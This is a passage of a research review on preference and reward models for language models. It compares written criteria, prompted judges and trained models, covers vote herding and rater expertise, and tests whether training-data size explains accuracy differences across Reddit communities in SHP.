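Spangher and colleagues built a dataset called CreativePreferences from decisions people had already made. It has 2.8 million texts and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. A typical task is to tell popular jokes from unpopular ones, or code changes that a project accepted from ones it rejected. The dataset includes 317 million judgements of these texts. Only 16 million are recorded individual decisions, and the rest come from totals of votes, likes and follows.

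The study compares three predictors on each task. The program model uses only the results of checks that a computer can run, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The criteria model also uses scores that a language model gives each text on criteria written in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. The full model is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on the texts themselves and their outcomes. The researchers trained it with and without the criterion scores and kept the better result.

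They measure each predictor by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen successful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Pairwise accuracy is a similar figure, but it compares only answers to the same question. The articulated share is the part of the full model's improvement over guessing that the criteria model also achieves:

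$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

One task uses upvotes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt. The criteria model has an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the articulated share is 0.165 divided by 0.292, or about 57%. The other 43% is the relative gap, which on this view comes from standards that people share but can't state.

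The full model is also better at choosing between texts written for the same prompt. Readers had favoured its top story about six percentage points more often than the criteria model's top story. For paper citations the difference was 17 points, and the full model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed this test.

### Spurious cues

A model trained on whole texts can also learn cues unrelated to quality. For the story task, Spangher and colleagues listed 70 such cues, including the density of blank lines, and used regression to subtract the part of the full model's scores that the cues could predict. This lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737 and, with the criteria model unchanged, raised the articulated share from 57% to 70%.

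The correction is strict, because some cues correlate with real quality and the regression removes both. A less strict test also gives the cues to the criteria model, which raises its AUC to about 0.69. Reading the text still adds about 0.10.

The researchers applied the harsh correction to thirteen tasks, and the full model stayed ahead of the criteria model on only three: story upvotes, paper citations and one task on public comments about regulations, where the lead was within the noise. The full model's score for predicting whether a conference accepted a paper fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the criteria model's 0.668. The researchers consider the other ten results uninformative because the correction removes too much. That is fair, but it leaves the case for unstated standards much stronger for stories and citations than for the other tasks.

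### Results by field

The full results include 28 tasks with a usable full model. For each field, the table gives the median articulated share and the range across tasks, calculated from those results before the harsh correction.

| Field | Tasks | Median articulated share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72–99% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
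| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Peer review | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

These medians match the main finding that people can articulate at least 85% of the recoverable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. But the share varies widely within fields. In coding, written criteria capture 92% of what the full model can predict about votes on programming answers, but only 72% of what it can predict about which changes a project accepts. The law and policy figure comes from public comments on proposed regulations, so it may not apply to legal advice on Reddit.

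The lowest figure for fiction, 27%, comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four Reddit communities pooled together. When the researchers fitted the criteria model to each community separately, its AUC rose from 0.61 to between 0.70 and 0.84. Much of each community's moderation standard was therefore easy to state, but the standards differed, so a single set of weights couldn't fit them all.

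Having checkable answers may not make preferences in mathematics easier to learn. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs that check correctness barely predict which answer the person asking will accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. The criteria model reaches 0.63, and its best criteria include a "brief, inevitable, clear argument". The programs may predict poorly even if correctness matters to the people asking, because most of the competing answers could be correct and programs can check an informal proof only crudely. Even where a proof can settle who is right, the choice between two answers can depend on how well each one explains the proof.

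Written criteria recover 85% of the predictable preference in humour, while programs recover only about 30%. This surprised the researchers, who had expected jokes to be among the hardest things to explain. However, one of the strongest criteria for jokes is "virality/shareability", which comes close to asking the language model to guess the votes. Applying this criterion depends on what the model already knows about jokes. The researchers acknowledge that the articulated share therefore depends on the language model doing the scoring as well as on the topic.

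### Gatekeepers, curators and crowds

The articulated share also depends on who decides. Its median is 91% when curators pick a few winners from a pool, 86% when a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each text, and 71% when a crowd votes. The same order appears within peer review, where the field stays constant. The share there is 64% for selection as a conference highlight, 61% for acceptance, and 58% for citations.

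Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by taking part in a group. In support, they report that the gap grows with the number of people behind each decision (a correlation of 0.46). This evidence is weak because, for votes and citations, the number of people is itself the outcome the models predict. They note in the study's appendix that the correlation mostly restates the difference between crowds and the other deciders.

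### Whether better criteria would close the gap

The gap could simply mean that nobody has found the right criteria yet. To estimate how much was missing, the researchers borrowed capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the fish in a second catch already carry tags from the first, few untagged fish remain in the lake. Here, language models propose criteria in rounds. If a fraction $\mu$ of the latest round's proposals are new, and that round raised the AUC by $G$, the value still to be found is at most roughly

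$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If a round adds 0.010 and 40% of its proposals are new, about 0.007 remains. The formula assumes that the search finds valuable criteria first.

For story upvotes, the estimated gain was 0.009, which would bring the criteria model to 0.674. But adding criteria from other published search methods brought it to 0.703. On ten of thirteen tasks, the added criteria improved the model by more than the estimate. The formula also gives zero whenever the last round does not improve the model. This happened with conference highlights, even though 59% of the proposals in that round were new and the other methods' criteria later added about 0.04. The estimate seems to describe what one search method would still find, which can be much less than what people could state.

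Adding the extra criteria and the allowance for missing ones reduces the average relative gap on those thirteen tasks from 38% to 21%. The gap nearly disappears on two of them, the BBC's most-read articles and changes to proposed regulations. On story upvotes, the full model is still ahead by 0.080. Better criteria therefore explain nearly half of the average gap. Hand-written rubrics from experts, which the study didn't include, might explain more.

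Other remedies had less effect. Optimising the prompts added at most 0.05 to the criteria model's AUC, and extrapolating to an ideal language-model judge changed it by at most 0.031. Combining the criteria with other kinds of statistical model made no difference. Fitting separate models to subfields also made no difference in the eight tasks where it was tried, none of which were moderation tasks.

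To find qualities the criteria did not cover, two annotators compared texts with large and small gaps. The large-gap texts were more often clearly written, surprising or new. These qualities are easy to name, but novelty is hard to judge from one text. The researchers tested this by giving the criteria model information about how the most similar texts in the training data had fared. This closed 46% of the gap for paper citations and none of it for jokes. For citations, then, part of what looks like a standard people cannot put into words is knowledge of what else researchers have published.

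### Hard to state and hard to predict

If unstated standards made topics unpredictable, the relative gap should be larger on tasks where even the full model does badly. Spangher and colleagues found almost no relationship between the relative gap and the full model's AUC, with a correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value. With 28 tasks, the 95% interval runs from −0.49 to 0.35, so a moderate link remains possible, but the tasks include every combination of large or small gap and high or low AUC.

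| Task | Full model's AUC | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of academic papers | 0.888 | 58% |
| Bounties for programming answers | 0.811 | 92% |
| Selection of papers as conference highlights | 0.639 | 64% |
| Selection for a best-of list of short fiction | 0.593 | 100% |

Citations are easy to predict from the text but hard to predict from written criteria. The fiction list is hard to predict from either, and the written criteria predict it as well as the full model does.

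Preference models, including the full model, learn from examples, so they can pick up a standard that nobody has stated. Unstated standards can therefore explain why a chatbot with a rubric does worse than a model trained on votes, but not why the trained model does worse on baking than on legal advice.

People may still share standards that they cannot put into words and that the trained model also misses. For conference papers, the average recommendation of half the reviewers predicts acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. Some of that difference arises because the conference bases its decision on those same reviews. The rest may reflect judgements that reviewers share and an eight-billion-parameter model has not learned. Finding such standards on a topic like baking would require evidence that people agree on pairs where the best trained models fail. This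 happened with images when all five designers chose one and the model picked the other.

Spangher and colleagues define the gap by what the criteria model fails to predict, and they argue that it reflects tacit knowledge by ruling out other explanations. They don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They trained one full model per task, so the smaller gaps could change with another run. Their labels are imperfect records of preference, because citations measure attention and maintainers may reject a good code change when they have other priorities. On most tasks they have only one overall outcome per text, so they can't separate a shared standard from the tastes of the particular people who decided.

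### Trained models and prompted judges on creative writing

Movva and colleagues used a different method and got a similar estimate of how much people can put into words. They found describable features in preference data, and predictions based on these features achieved 67% of a trained preference model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators had explained their choices in writing. About 60% of their explanations matched at least one feature the method found in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

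Creative writing has the most evidence on the other half of the question, whether learning from examples beats asking a chatbot to judge. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare the two:

- Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, collected 2,480 pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, with votes as labels. They balanced the pairs so that longer stories had no advantage.
- Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five sources, four of which used experts.
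- Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, wrote 1,133 items that each ask for the best of four stories. Four language models ranked most of the stories and people checked the rankings.
- Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had trained annotators score answers to creative requests and made 1,800 pairs, after removing answers with factual or grammatical faults.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Best prompted chatbot | Best trained model |
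|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 50% | Near 50% | 74% |
| Xia and colleagues | 25% | 66% | 75% |
| Ying and colleagues (English pairs) | 50% | 69% | 82% |

The best trained model wins on all four, as the view predicts. Prompted chatbots do poorly in marketing too. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), their rankings of models typically correlated with those of human panels at no more than 0.35.

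These comparisons only loosely test written criteria, though. A prompted chatbot's choices depend on its own preferences as well as the instructions, and those preferences may differ from the voters'. A model trained on the same group's votes has an advantage, and the best models on the Reddit stories had been trained on 43,827 earlier pairs from the same forum. When Fein and colleagues asked 46 crowd workers to compare new stories written by chatbots, the workers preferred the story that the trained model ranked best out of 64 to the one it ranked worst 57% of the time, and preferred the worst-ranked story 41% of the time. That margin is small for the two extremes of a ranking, so much of what the model had learned may have been the taste of one forum. The best prompted chatbot did no better than chance on the same stories.

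A model's skill can also fail to carry over between benchmarks. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model on paragraphs that a chatbot wrote and an expert then edited, with the edited version always labelled the winner. Experienced writers agreed with the model's choices between new paragraphs 66% of the time. But when Xia and colleagues tested a model from this work on their own items, it picked the best of four stories only 24% of the time, no better than guessing. The labels for those items come largely from language models that scored stories on five stated criteria, so the two benchmarks may measure different qualities. The model may also have learned to recognise an editor's corrections more than good writing in general. Either way, the result doesn't fit the idea of one shared standard of good prose that any model could learn from enough examples.

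In the benchmark by Ying and colleagues, accuracy varied widely between trained models. Ordinary preference models averaged 52.7%, slightly below the 53.9% for prompted chatbots. The 82% in the table comes from a single model that writes out its reasoning before choosing. Two other models of the same type scored 57% and 63% on the English pairs. The average for ordinary models is uncertain because two different models have the same English accuracy in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

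The same study reports that accuracy varies widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, one model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%, which is consistent with two and nine correct answers out of eleven. With so few pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is about 15 points, so such differences are weak evidence about whether poetry is harder to judge than other writing.

If the standards for good writing resist words, forcing a model to explain its choice might make the choice less accurate. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when they trained models to reason first. However, *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a model that writes a critique before choosing, compared with about 78% for the best ordinary preference models on the same benchmark. The best model on the pairs from Ying and colleagues also reasons first, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored only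 48% on the English pairs. Explaining a choice evidently doesn't have a consistent effect on accuracy.

Better criteria can also capture some of what prompted judges miss. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), chatbots compared sections of academic papers by human experts with versions written by language models, and preferred the machine-written version 63.5% to 84.6% of the time. The researchers then repeatedly rewrote the scoring rubric, using expert sections as examples, until it favoured the human writing, and the result held on new papers. They assumed that the human version was better and didn't ask readers, so the rubric may partly work by detecting machine-written text.

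Spangher and colleagues tried the same technique on joke upvotes, where the labels are real votes. A rubric of eight criteria reached an AUC of 0.678, almost as high as the 0.689 from their own set of 74. Combining these criteria with those from all the other methods raised the AUC to 0.721, while the full model scored 0.747.

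## The view that voters and voting procedures make the difference

The same two answers can get different labels depending on who votes and how a website collects the votes. Both factors could explain the gaps between topics. Voters who know a subject may judge answers more consistently, which would give a model a clearer pattern to learn. Forums also show some comments to more readers than others, display the running score and delete comments that break their rules, all of which can distort the labels more in some communities than in others. Either explanation could be true without the other, because voters may or may not know the subject, whatever procedure a site uses.

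Nobody can test the claim about expertise on SHP alone, because the dataset contains no information about the voters. Its creators note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, English-speaking countries, but they have no such figures for individual forums. The people voting on the physics forum may or may not be physicists. Anyone who attributes the 80% accuracy on legal advice to expert voters is inferring their expertise from the forum's name.

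### Votes that follow earlier votes

People may upvote a comment partly because others already have, which researchers call herding. A good comment would attract both early and late votes even without herding, so it takes an experiment to separate herding from quality. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe an experiment on 101,281 comments on a news website similar to Reddit. Over five months, they gave some comments an artificial upvote or downvote as soon as the comments appeared and left others alone.

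MIT News reported that the next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote a comment given an artificial upvote, and that such comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes attracted more downvotes, but other readers also corrected them with upvotes, and the two effects cancelled out. One of the researchers explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) that the extra votes did not seem to attract a different kind of voter, so at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

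Herding also seemed to vary by topic. It appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, information technology, general news or "fun". Such a difference could make votes harder to predict on some topics than on others, but the list doesn't divide neatly into matters of fact and matters of taste. A significant effect on one topic and none on another also doesn't establish that the topics differ, especially if one has fewer comments.

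The average herding effect of 25% is large enough to reverse some labels, mostly in close pairs. Suppose two comments would end with 50 and 45 points if everyone voted independently. If a lucky early upvote raises the second comment's final score by 25%, it gets 56 points and wins. A comment that would otherwise get 25 points would reach only 31 and still lose. In the SHP pair about raspberry seeds, the reply about the enzyme won by 340 points to 166, a margin too wide for an average effect to explain.

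SHP's timestamp rule offsets the earlier comment's head start, but it can't remove the effect of a lucky first vote for the later comment. The Stanford group warns that models trained on SHP may not predict the choices of people who vote without seeing a score.

Herding, in which voters follow earlier votes, can make votes harder or easier to predict. When the first vote is arbitrary, later votes depend partly on chance, which limits how accurately a model can predict them from the text. But if early voters consistently favour jokes, herding amplifies a preference that a model can detect, so votes could become easier to predict even as they become a worse guide to quality.

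### Exposure and moderation

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit itself. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their programs picked a new post and a new comment and randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

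| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the experiment | 93,019 | 96,486 |
| Effect of one upvote on the average final score | +11.0% | No significant change |
| Effect of one downvote on the average final score | −5.2% | −37.4% |

The percentages are imprecise because a few comments with very high scores dominate the averages. Other tests less sensitive to extreme scores did find that an upvote tended to raise comments' scores.

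The effect of downvotes on comments is very different from the 2013 result, perhaps because the two sites order comments differently. The site in the 2013 study showed the newest comments first, so an extra vote could influence readers' opinions but couldn't change a comment's position. On Reddit, votes also affect position, and by default readers see only the top 200 comments. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a long thread, a single downvote may be enough to push a comment out of sight.

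This kind of distortion should depend on thread length. The comments in the experiment came from whichever post was rising fastest on Reddit's front page, where popular posts can attract thousands of comments. On a small forum where a question gets a dozen replies, every reply stays visible, so one early downvote should do less harm.

Communities may also differ in how strongly they respond to a visible score. Among the 500 forums with the most posts in the experiment, 22% showed a significant effect of the upvote, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some forums clearly respond, but the others may have had too few posts to show an effect, since the forums averaged fewer than 200 posts each. Sample size may not fully explain the difference, because the number of submissions a forum received was almost unrelated to whether it showed an effect.

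Moderation could make preferences easier or harder to predict. The moderators of SHP's history forum are strict and expect answers to cite sources, which gives voters a clear standard. But when they delete bad answers, they also remove the easy comparisons and leave pairs that are closer in quality. The SteamSHP models' accuracy on history was near the middle of the table, but the forum has too few test pairs to show which effect is stronger.

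Voters are also a minority of readers. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of users of social websites only read. If the other 10% have unusual tastes, the labels reflect those tastes. Active users may also differ from other readers in different ways on a baking forum than on a legal forum.

### Three websites, one model

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba made the most direct comparison of voting communities in the trial that led them to choose StackExchange for their large training run. They collected 800,000 preference pairs from each of three websites and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on each set. They trained a fourth model only on data from StackExchange's mathematics site. The table gives the models' accuracy on preference pairs from other sources.

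| Training data | Arena votes | Correctness (PPE) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |

The websites differ in much more than their voters, so StackExchange's lead may not be due to expert voters giving better labels. On StackExchange, a professional question-and-answer network, people answer specific questions, much as a chatbot does, while many comments on Reddit are conversation. The subjects and voting rules also differ. For example, the person who asks a question on StackExchange can mark one answer as accepted.

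Labels based on net votes also partly favor early replies unless researchers check which reply came first, and the size of that error can vary between websites.

Even the ranking of the communities depends on the test. The Reddit model is eight points more accurate than the Quora model on RewardBench but five points less accurate on Arena votes. If one group of voters simply gave better labels, its model should do better on both tests.

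The mathematics model is more informative because it keeps the website's format and voting rules but narrows the subject. It does about as well as the general StackExchange model. This suggests that the particular subject matters less than something common to the whole network, which could be its voters, its rules or its style of answer.

The trial also measures how well one community's votes help predict other people's choices. A forum's votes could be easy to predict but of little use for predicting anyone else's choices, so these figures can't show whether votes on StackExchange are more predictable than votes on Reddit.

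### Style and the type of rater

When the same researchers corrected for style in their main experiment, the results changed much less for HelpSteer2 than for Arena votes and GPT-4's labels. They describe HelpSteer2's labels as expert annotations, so the difference fits the idea that people who know a subject are less influenced by an answer's style.

Wang and colleagues offer quality control as a different explanation. HelpSteer2's raters followed written guidelines, and NVIDIA filtered out the most disputed cases. Because raters often disagreed about length, this filter may have removed many of the pairs in which style was decisive. This explanation doesn't depend on the raters' expertise.

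Guidelines alone don't seem to keep style from affecting labels. GPT-4 also followed guidelines when it labelled its pairs, and style still affected the results. A lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain this either, because GPT-4 knew more about most subjects than a typical Arena visitor.

### Doctors, counsellors and lay people

Better evidence on expertise comes from studies in which experts and lay people rate the same answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots each answer the same 30 questions from a Reddit medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

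The reliability of the average rating was almost the same in both groups, at 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people, where 1 means perfect consistency. But averages become more reliable as raters are added. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater, the average of $k$ independent raters has a reliability of

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

Working backwards gives 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person. Both are low, and the margins of error overlap, so the study doesn't establish that individual physicians agree more than individual lay people do. The groups also rated different qualities.

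| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Lay people: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the chatbots while lay people rated them about equally, but the figures only partly support this. Lay ratings for clear steps spread over 0.71 points, more than physicians' ratings for accuracy, and ranked the chatbots in the same order. Lay ratings for ease of understanding reversed that order. A single vote for the better answer combines such qualities, so lay voters might agree or disagree with physicians depending on how much they value ease of understanding.

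Expertise made a clearer difference in a study of emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. Two raters from a university counselling programme, 94 lay people and two language models (Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5) judged how far the replies comforted the person, offered a new perspective, or endorsed the person's own view of events.

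| Agreement between | Comfort | New perspective | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and trained average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two language models | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A language model and the trained average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| A language model and the lay average | 0.40–0.42 | 0.30–0.39 | 0.34–0.40 |

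The figures for two lay raters use a slightly different statistic from the rest, but this can't explain such a large gap on comfort and perspective. The trained raters' agreement on endorsement is much less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. In 12 of the 30 cases where both trained raters identified endorsement, most lay votes missed it.

The language models matched the trained raters better than the lay raters, as the claim about expertise predicts. Part of this difference comes from noise, because the average of about three inconsistent people is unreliable. More votes would reduce the noise. By the formula above, twenty independent lay raters would have a reliability of 0.88 on comfort, nearly the same as the 0.89 for two trained raters. A large crowd could therefore give labels as consistent as a small expert panel's, although it would still miss whatever most lay people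 overlook. Herding makes extra votes less useful, because votes that follow earlier votes aren't independent.

Consistent ratings of particular qualities also don't guarantee a preference between answers. GPT-5.6 wrote some of the replies acting as a friend and others acting as a therapist. The friend's replies endorsed people's views more and challenged them less, but lay people rated both kinds about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

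Language models don't always judge like experts, even when there is a correct answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and a language-model judge used reference answers to mark responses as right or wrong, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.649. When they disagreed, the experts tended to notice clinically relevant errors, while the model relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference.

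### Experts who disagree

Experts in the same field can agree often or hardly at all, depending on the task. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that physicians agreed less about how difficult a question was than about whether an answer was correct.

Agreement between people varies widely within law. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments written by chatbots, each pair supporting the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs (56%), only about 1.5 standard errors above the 90 expected by chance. But in Lv and colleagues' study of research reports, law had the highest agreement of any topic, at about 75%.

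Experts agreed more when they marked exam answers. In *LEXam* (2025), three people with Swiss master's degrees in law scored 50 answers from 0 to 10 after brief instructions. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of only 0.49. A consistent difference in strictness between markers lowers kappa but not correlation. A strict marker and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer in every pair, so correlation is probably the better measure of whether they agree on preferences.

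When each of the three experts was left out in turn, a panel of language models came closer than that expert to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. The comparison gives the panel an advantage, because combining several models' scores removes some of the noise that remains in one person's scores.

Labels from legal experts may also be harder for some models to predict than labels from the public. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) gave eight language models questions about contracts that lay people and legal professionals had answered in an earlier study. Most of the models' answers were closer to the lay people's, who tended to believe courts would enforce unfair terms that nobody had truly agreed to. A preference model built on such a language model might predict lay votes on legal advice more easily than lawyers' votes, at least before training on either.

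### Agreement that comes from guidelines

Guidelines can raise agreement without making raters more expert. Suppose ten people with no medical training choose between pairs of medical answers by guessing. Any two of them will agree half the time. If they are then given a guideline to prefer the answer that recommends seeing a doctor, they will agree on almost every pair in which only one answer does so. A preference model would quickly learn the rule, which would make their choices easy to predict.

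This makes high agreement in specialist datasets hard to interpret. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) contains 1,331 legal preference pairs labelled according to a rubric. When people rechecked 5% of them without seeing the earlier labels, they agreed about 80% of the time, far more than the two law graduates did. The rubric may have raised agreement, but the pairs were probably also easier to judge. The winning answers came more often from leading commercial models and the losing ones from mid-sized models, so the two answers in a pair may have differed more in quality.

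Agreement can be high without human raters. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, built a separate benchmark with the same name, using four language models as judges. The judges checked whether each answer was faithful to the source documents, correct and complete, and a fixed rule turned these verdicts into preferences. Labels from the other judges matched the main judge's choice of winner in 91.7% of pairs and reversed it in 1.2%. Franzone and colleagues caution that this doesn't replace checks by legal experts, although experts did write the questions and reference answers.

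But written instructions don't always produce agreement. The lay raters of emotional support used a version of the trained raters' detailed rubric and still hardly agreed on endorsement. Some rubrics evidently require skills or practice that their users lack.

For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA recruited specialists and gave raters guidelines. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report that raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for questions in other languages, but no such qualification for general questions. Under the guidelines for code, raters considered whether a program had enough explanatory comments, which someone could judge without being a software engineer. Because NVIDIA filtered out disagreement, the published kappas can't show whether the specialists agreed more than other raters would have.

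The dataset contains a hint that the annotation firm affects the labels. Raters from Scale AI, who judged the general, science and code questions, mostly called one answer clearly better. Raters from Translated, who judged the questions in other languages, more often called one answer only slightly better. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that the firms may have trained their raters differently, or that the questions in other languages were easier and so produced answers of more similar quality.

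Milder ratings probably explain why weighted kappa is lower for other languages than for general questions. Kappa compares the squared differences between raters with those expected by chance. The expected differences are smaller when most ratings lie near the middle of the scale, so the same amount of disagreement gives a lower kappa. The published spread of ratings implies an average squared difference of about 0.9 for both groups, so the raters for other languages seem to have disagreed no more than those for general questions.

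## The view that hard topics lack good training data

A preference model may do badly on a topic simply because it was trained on too few examples of people's choices on that topic, or too many misleading ones. If so, the gaps between topics are temporary, and more or cleaner examples about baking would raise accuracy on baking to the level of legal advice.

The best argument for this view is that accuracy usually rises with data, and topics have very different amounts of it. In SHP, the largest community has 57,096 training pairs and the smallest has 2,706, a 21-fold difference. Spangher and colleagues retrained their full model on growing fractions of the data for two tasks: predicting which answers earned bounties (rewards that users offer for a good answer) on a mathematics site, and doing the same on a programming site. The AUC rose by about 0.03 with each doubling of the data and had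 not levelled off. If every topic followed that slope, a 21-fold difference in data, or 4.4 doublings, would change the AUC by about 0.13, which is roughly the size of the gap between baking and legal advice.

Other work finds smaller returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a chatbot's answers can improve under the guidance of a preference model trained on $M$ comparisons. They prove that the possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

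$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $K$ limits how far the chatbot may move from its original behaviour. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from 2,706 comparisons to 57,096 raises the gain by only 18%. This leaves out a factor for how well comparisons on one question carry over to others. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, but a large preference model supplied the labels in place of people, and the outcome was the improvement in answers, not pairwise accuracy.

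### Larger communities, lower accuracy

The SHP documentation, copied on DagsHub, lists the number of training pairs for each community. The table shows these numbers alongside SteamSHP-Large's accuracy.

| Community | Training pairs | Size rank | Accuracy | Accuracy rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 57,096 | 1 | 71.5% | 13 | 144 |
| Cooking | 45,710 | 2 | 72.0% | 12 | 100 |
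| Baking | 44,007 | 3 | 66.6% | 18 | 225 |
| Debate (Change My View) | 38,173 | 4 | 69.8% | 14 | 100 |
| Academia | 31,450 | 5 | 74.4% | 8 | 9 |
| Science fiction | 29,382 | 6 | 72.7% | 11 | 25 |
| Legal advice | 21,170 | 7 | 79.6% | 2 | 25 |
| Simple explanations | 19,592 | 8 | 73.1% | 9 | 1 |
| General science | 13,316 | 9 | 69.3% | 15 | 36 |
| Philosophy | 10,307 | 10 | 68.4% | 17 | 49 |
| Human resources | 8,295 | 11 | 75.1% | 6 | 25 |
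| Physics | 7,364 | 12 | 78.9% | 4 | 64 |
| Medical | 6,449 | 13 | 69.2% | 16 | 9 |
| Anthropology | 3,910 | 14 | 79.3% | 3 | 121 |
| Veterinary | 3,300 | 15 | 77.0% | 5 | 100 |
| History | 3,264 | 16 | 74.8% | 7 | 81 |
| Cars | 3,227 | 17 | 73.0% | 10 | 49 |
| Social science | 2,706 | 18 | 82.3% | 1 | 289 |

A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain the gaps, because the model is less accurate on some communities that have far more training pairs. Baking has 13 times as many pairs as the veterinary forum, but the model is ten points less accurate on baking. Engineering has nearly eight times as many as physics, but the model is seven points less accurate on engineering.

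Spearman's rank correlation summarises the whole table. It is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $d$ for the difference between a community's two ranks and $n = 18$ communities,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 1452}{18 \times 323} \approx -0.50$$

This correlation is a new calculation from the two sets of published figures. The accuracies of the larger SteamSHP-XL also give −0.50. If size and accuracy were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

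It is more certain that the correlation is not positive than that it is negative. Several of the small communities have fewer than 300 test pairs, so their accuracies are unreliable. Among the 11 communities with more than 500 test pairs, the correlation is −0.23, which could easily be due to chance.

### Why size is a poor measure of supply

More data could still help despite the negative correlation. Stanford NLP trained one model on all the communities together, so pairs about medicine and other topics could have helped it predict preferences in the veterinary forum. A community's own pairs are therefore only part of the data that helps the model predict preferences there.

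The table also counts pairs that the model wasn't trained on. Stanford NLP used only 125,000 of the 392,000 available pairs, including Anthropic's. The selection must have removed between 64% and 76% of the Reddit pairs, depending on how many of Anthropic's were too long to use. Stanford NLP hasn't published how many remained in each community. The selection probably narrowed the differences in size between communities, because it allowed at most five pairs per post. The dataset has at most 7,500 posts from any community, and 90% of them went into training, so no community can have supplied more than about 34,000 pairs, and engineering must have lost at least two fifths of its total.

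Large communities may also be harder to predict for other reasons. A community's size in the table depends heavily on how long its threads are, because a post with five comments can supply at most 10 pairs, while one with 50 can supply up to 1,225. Long threads may contain more near-duplicate answers, jokes and comments that few voters read. Any of these could make votes less predictable and hide a real benefit from having more pairs.

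*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) removes the first of these complications by training a two-billion-parameter model on one SHP community at a time. It tests each model on 1,000 pairs.

| Community | Training pairs | Model trained on this community | SteamSHP-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
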